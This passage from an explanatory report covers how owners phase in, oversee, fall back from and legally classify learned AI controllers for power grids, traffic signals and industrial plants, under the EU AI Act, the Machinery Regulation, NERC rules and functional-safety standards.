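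A controller should be tested alongside copies of itself and, where possible, competitors' products. Plants that act at about the same time can cause problems even without AI. In the Iberian blackout, renewable plants cut their output within a short period and together pushed up the voltage. A grid company can reduce the risk by limiting how fast each plant may change its output, or by staggering when controllers act.

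### Moving up, moving down and taking over

After running in parallel without acting, a controller can move up one level at a time, for one kind of action at a time. The owner should write down the criteria before the trial starts, because it is tempting to relax them once a project has momentum. Reasonable criteria include:

- In a sample of cases, operators decide before seeing the controller's proposal, and the controller's choices turn out at least as well as theirs.
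- Measured results stay within a stated margin of the controller's predictions.
- The shield corrects the controller no more often than it did in simulation.
- Every shift has taken back manual control in a drill, within the last time to decide.

The share of proposals that operators accept is a poor criterion by itself, because it rises when they stop checking. Even 600 proposals in a row without harm show only that the rate of harmful proposals is below 0.5 per cent (3/600), with 95 per cent confidence. At ten proposals a day, collecting that record takes two months, and there could still be up to 18 harmful actions a year. The shield and the backup controller have to be able to deal with those before the approval requirement is removed.

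The triggers for moving down should need no meeting.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings are missing or contradict one another | The backup controller takes over at once |
| An alarm reports unfamiliar conditions | The controller needs approval if there is time for it; otherwise the backup takes over |
| The shield corrects far more actions than in simulation | The controller needs approval until engineers find the cause |
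| The developer retrains the controller or engineers change the network | The controller returns to running in parallel |
| The operator is uneasy | The operator lowers the level without having to justify it |

Moving the controller down to approval is the wrong response in a fast emergency, because the operator would have to judge a stream of proposals from a suspect controller with less time for each than on a quiet day. If the last time to decide has passed or is close, a simple backup should hold the system steady while the operator works out what has happened.

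Returning to manual control also takes more than switching the controller off, because some of its actions may still be under way. With tertiary reserve, for example, at least 12.5 minutes pass between an order and full output. Suppose 200 MW is missing and the program has already ordered 150 MW. An operator who doesn't know this may order another 200 MW and create a surplus of 150 MW. A handover could therefore go as follows:

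1. The controller stops starting new actions, and the backup holds the present settings or moves them to safe ones.
2. The screen lists every action still under way and when it will take effect.
3. The operator confirms which equipment is now under manual control.
4. The operator deals with the most urgent limit first, using tools that don't depend on the controller.
5. A second person checks that no part of the system is without a controller or under the command of two.

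Some drills should start without warning, on a training simulator, with the grid in an unusual layout left by the controller. If 30 operators train in groups of five, one group a month, each operator practises twice a year. The owner should time every drill. If operators need 12 minutes to take over and the system can run safely for only eight without them, they can't serve as the controller's backup on their own, and an automatic backup has to cover at least the other four minutes.

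## Legal duties and the safety case

European Union law classifies a controller by its purpose and by what could happen if it fails, so keeping a person in charge of every decision does little to lighten the owner's legal duties. In the United States, grid companies must meet binding reliability standards, but most of what agencies have published about AI in control systems is advice.

### When EU law treats a controller as high-risk

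The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One of its lists, Annex III, includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers redefined "safety component" in July 2026, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A controller can now qualify in either of two ways:

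- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property;
- its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

AI used solely for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or automation, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the duties just by calling its controller an optimiser.

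The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add the further condition that a member state must have formally identified the organisation using the AI as critical. A national grid company probably meets this condition, while a small town's road department may not, so the same signal controller could be high-risk in one place and not in another. The draft, from May 2026, predates the new definition, and the Commission had not finalised the guidelines by September.

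The gas category covers treatment plants, so it could include a plant like Fadhili if it were in Europe. Rail is not in Annex III, though AI in a rail system can be high-risk under separate product rules. Most factories and chemical plants are also outside Annex III.

### Duties and dates

The provider, usually the vendor, must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, and write technical documentation. It must also build in automatic logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The deployer (the grid company, city or plant owner) must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the controller, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. For a large company, fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

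Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance. Among the systems listed in Annex III, outside assessors currently handle only biometric ones. A grid company should therefore treat a vendor's declaration of conformity as self-reported evidence.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements and duties for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure |
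| 2 August 2028 | The same for AI in products under EU product-safety law, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for public authorities' older systems to comply |

A system already in use when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2030 at the latest. The 2030 deadline is in a paragraph about systems that were on the market before the rules applied, so a city that buys a newly designed signal controller in 2028 should expect to comply immediately. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's overview, instead presents 2030 as the deadline for all public-authority systems.

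### A tool that advises on grid topology

A tool that proposes topology actions to a national grid company's operators, and leaves the choice to them, is probably not high-risk if the vendor sells it to reduce redispatch costs. Its purpose is then optimisation, and the company's existing security calculation should catch bad advice before anyone switches a line. The Commission places similar tools outside the high-risk class, including one that warns a control centre of likely outages so that operators can switch loads.

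The answer could change if the tool's N-1 check replaced the company's own. An error in the tool's check might then leave the grid in a state where the failure of a single line would cause a blackout, without the operator knowing.

The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also conflict. The page classifies a tool that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. Many control-room tools fit both descriptions.

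Human involvement, such as an operator's approval, can help exempt a tool that would otherwise be high-risk only if it shows that the tool does a minor job, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A vendor that relies on this exemption still has to register the tool. A tool without neural networks may still be covered, because the amended Act's list of AI technologies includes systems based on "search and optimisation".

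### An automatic signal controller

A controller that changes traffic lights by itself is a clearer case, because the Commission lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. For a similar system, it mentions the risks of collisions, gridlock and delays to ambulances. It excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing the signals. Google's Green Light, which sends recommendations to engineers, looks closer to the excluded software.

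A conflict monitor prevents conflicting greens but not gridlock or a trapped ambulance, which weakens a vendor's objection that the draft guidelines take backup systems into account. The vendor has a better argument if no member state has identified the city's road authority as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's reading of the draft, calls the combined conditions a "narrow gateway". But the critical-entity condition is the Commission's interpretation, and its guidelines don't bind the courts, so a city that expects to run a controller for 15 years shouldn't depend on that condition.

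Cities should also check whether the contract for signal software describes it as a planning aid and forbids turning it into a high-risk system. If a city connects such software directly to the lights, the city can become the provider, with all the provider's duties. The vendor would not have to hand over its documentation or explain the software's known failures.

### Machinery in factories

A program that decides which job goes next is not normally a safety component of a machine. The EU machinery rules matter more when learned software performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Machines with such behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space.

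The 2026 amendment removed machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. A factory owner who links a new controller to a machine can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a hazard the manufacturer didn't plan for.

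### American rules and advice

NERC, the North American grid reliability body, writes binding standards for companies that run the high-voltage grid. A commentator on Energy Central, an industry website, points out that NERC's cybersecurity standards do not mention AI, mainly because NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important. Grid companies that use AI must still follow the general standards. They must staff real-time control posts with certified operators and assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. They must also authorise and document software changes on important control systems, which would probably include installing a retrained neural network.

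The main American document on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is advisory. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with partners in six other countries. Its four principles for owners are to understand AI, consider whether the task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe measures. The agencies warn about models that become less accurate as a process changes, false alarms that distract operators, and staff who lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

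Most of their examples of AI close to the equipment involve prediction or anomaly detection. Few involve AI that chooses actions, so the owner of a learned controller will have to work out many of the details.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Act, as amended | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Commission's classification guidelines | Draft, and advice even when final |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 |
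| NERC reliability standards | Binding on the companies they cover |
| CISA's principles | Advice |
| IEC and ISO standards | Voluntary, unless a law, regulator or contract requires them |

### Why functional-safety standards fit badly

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as a plant interlock, responding correctly. The general standard for it, IEC 61508, sets four levels of reliability. At level 2, a safety function that works continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years. Showing this by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, so the standard also relies on how engineers develop the software. They write down each requirement, trace it through the design and code, and test it.

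A trained network doesn't suit this process. Engineers can't identify which weights make a controller respect a line limit, whereas in conventional software they could find the line of code responsible. Common test measures, such as the share of the code that the tests have run, also lose their meaning, because a network runs nearly the same code for every input and a single test can score close to 100 per cent. The 2010 edition also recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

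In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on the problem. It sorts AI technology into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, AI that can affect one only indirectly, and AI that engineers have isolated so that it can't affect one.

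The report contains no requirements, so a vendor can't certify a controller against it. But it supports a practical design in which conventional engineering provides the safety functions and the learned controller works within the limits they set. IEC 61508 then applies to the interlock or backup controller, and is well suited to either.

### A safety case for a signal controller

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Suppose a city wants to replace the actuated signals at 12 junctions with a learned controller. The main claim of the safety case could be that version 3 of the controller causes no more injuries at these junctions than the existing signals.

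The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that people can check.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would void it | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting greens can't stay on | Technicians create a conflict at each junction and time the monitor's response | New road layout or monitor settings | Still valid |
| Pedestrians have time to cross | Tests of the fixed minimum greens, with measured road widths and walking speeds | A wider road or slower pedestrians | Still valid |
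| Nobody waits more than four minutes | Tests of a fixed cap, including with a broken sensor | A change to the cap or the sensors | Still valid |
| The old signal plan takes over if data fails | Drills in which technicians disconnect sensors | New sensors or software | Repeat some drills |
| Queues don't block junctions or ambulances more often than before | Replay of past days, a parallel run and a limited live trial | Traffic outside the tested range | Reopen |
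| False vehicle data doesn't cause dangerous queues | An attack by an independent team | A new version or a new kind of attack | Reopen |

The conditions in the third column matter because a safety case can fail without any change to the controller. A 13-second minimum green is enough for the 15-metre road in the earlier example. But if a care home opens nearby and many residents walk at 0.8 metres per second, they will need almost 19 seconds to cross, and the second step will no longer hold.

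The step about queues has the weakest evidence, and accident counts add little. If the 12 junctions had six injury accidents in the trial year, the true rate could be about two to thirteen a year. The city should also count warning signs that occur more often than accidents, such as cars running red lights and ambulances stuck in queues.

A safety case can also turn into a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed serious dangers. A city can reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to argue that the controller is unsafe.

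### Logs and retraining

Investigators need to be able to reconstruct each decision, so the log should record the time, the sensor readings, the software version, the action the controller proposed, any correction by the shield, and what the signals did. For a tree search, it should also include the forecasts, the random seed and the number of simulations. Without that number, engineers may not be able to reproduce a search that stopped at a time limit.

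Decision logs are cheap to store. A controller that decides every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day. At two kilobytes each, six months of decisions take up about 6 gigabytes per junction. Six months is the AI Act's usual minimum for keeping logs, but a city should keep them longer, because a lawsuit may start later and a problem that appears only in winter may take two winters to understand.

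Retraining can change the controller's behaviour even if the code stays the same, so every step that depends on that behaviour should be reopened after retraining. Three of the six steps in the table remain valid because they depend on fixed rules or separate hardware. A city that retrains often saves work by keeping as many safety functions as possible outside the trained network.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. For example, a provider could specify that it will retrain the network every three months with the same reward, actions and limits, and install the result only if it passes a fixed set of tests. An older system that is still exempt becomes subject to the full duties if it undergoes a "significant" design change. The amendment doesn't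 specify whether ordinary retraining is significant, so owners should get the provider's position in writing.

### Who answers for an accident

The AI Act sets duties and fines but doesn't determine who compensates victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless, and a court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Cities and grid companies can also be liable under national law for their own mistakes, such as ignoring an alarm. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, which often gives public bodies some protection from lawsuits.

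Suppose the vendor retrains the signal controller, the city skips the agreed tests, and an ambulance gets stuck in a queue that the old version would have cleared. The patient's family may have a claim against the vendor for a defective product and another against the city for negligence. The contract can divide the cost between vendor and city, but it can't take away the family's rights. The log would record which version was running, and the safety case would list the tests the city had agreed to repeat.

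Blaming the operator on duty makes sense only if that person could have prevented the harm. For each hazard, the safety case should state who can intervene, what they would see and how long they would have to act. If drills show that this time is too short, whoever approved the design is responsible.
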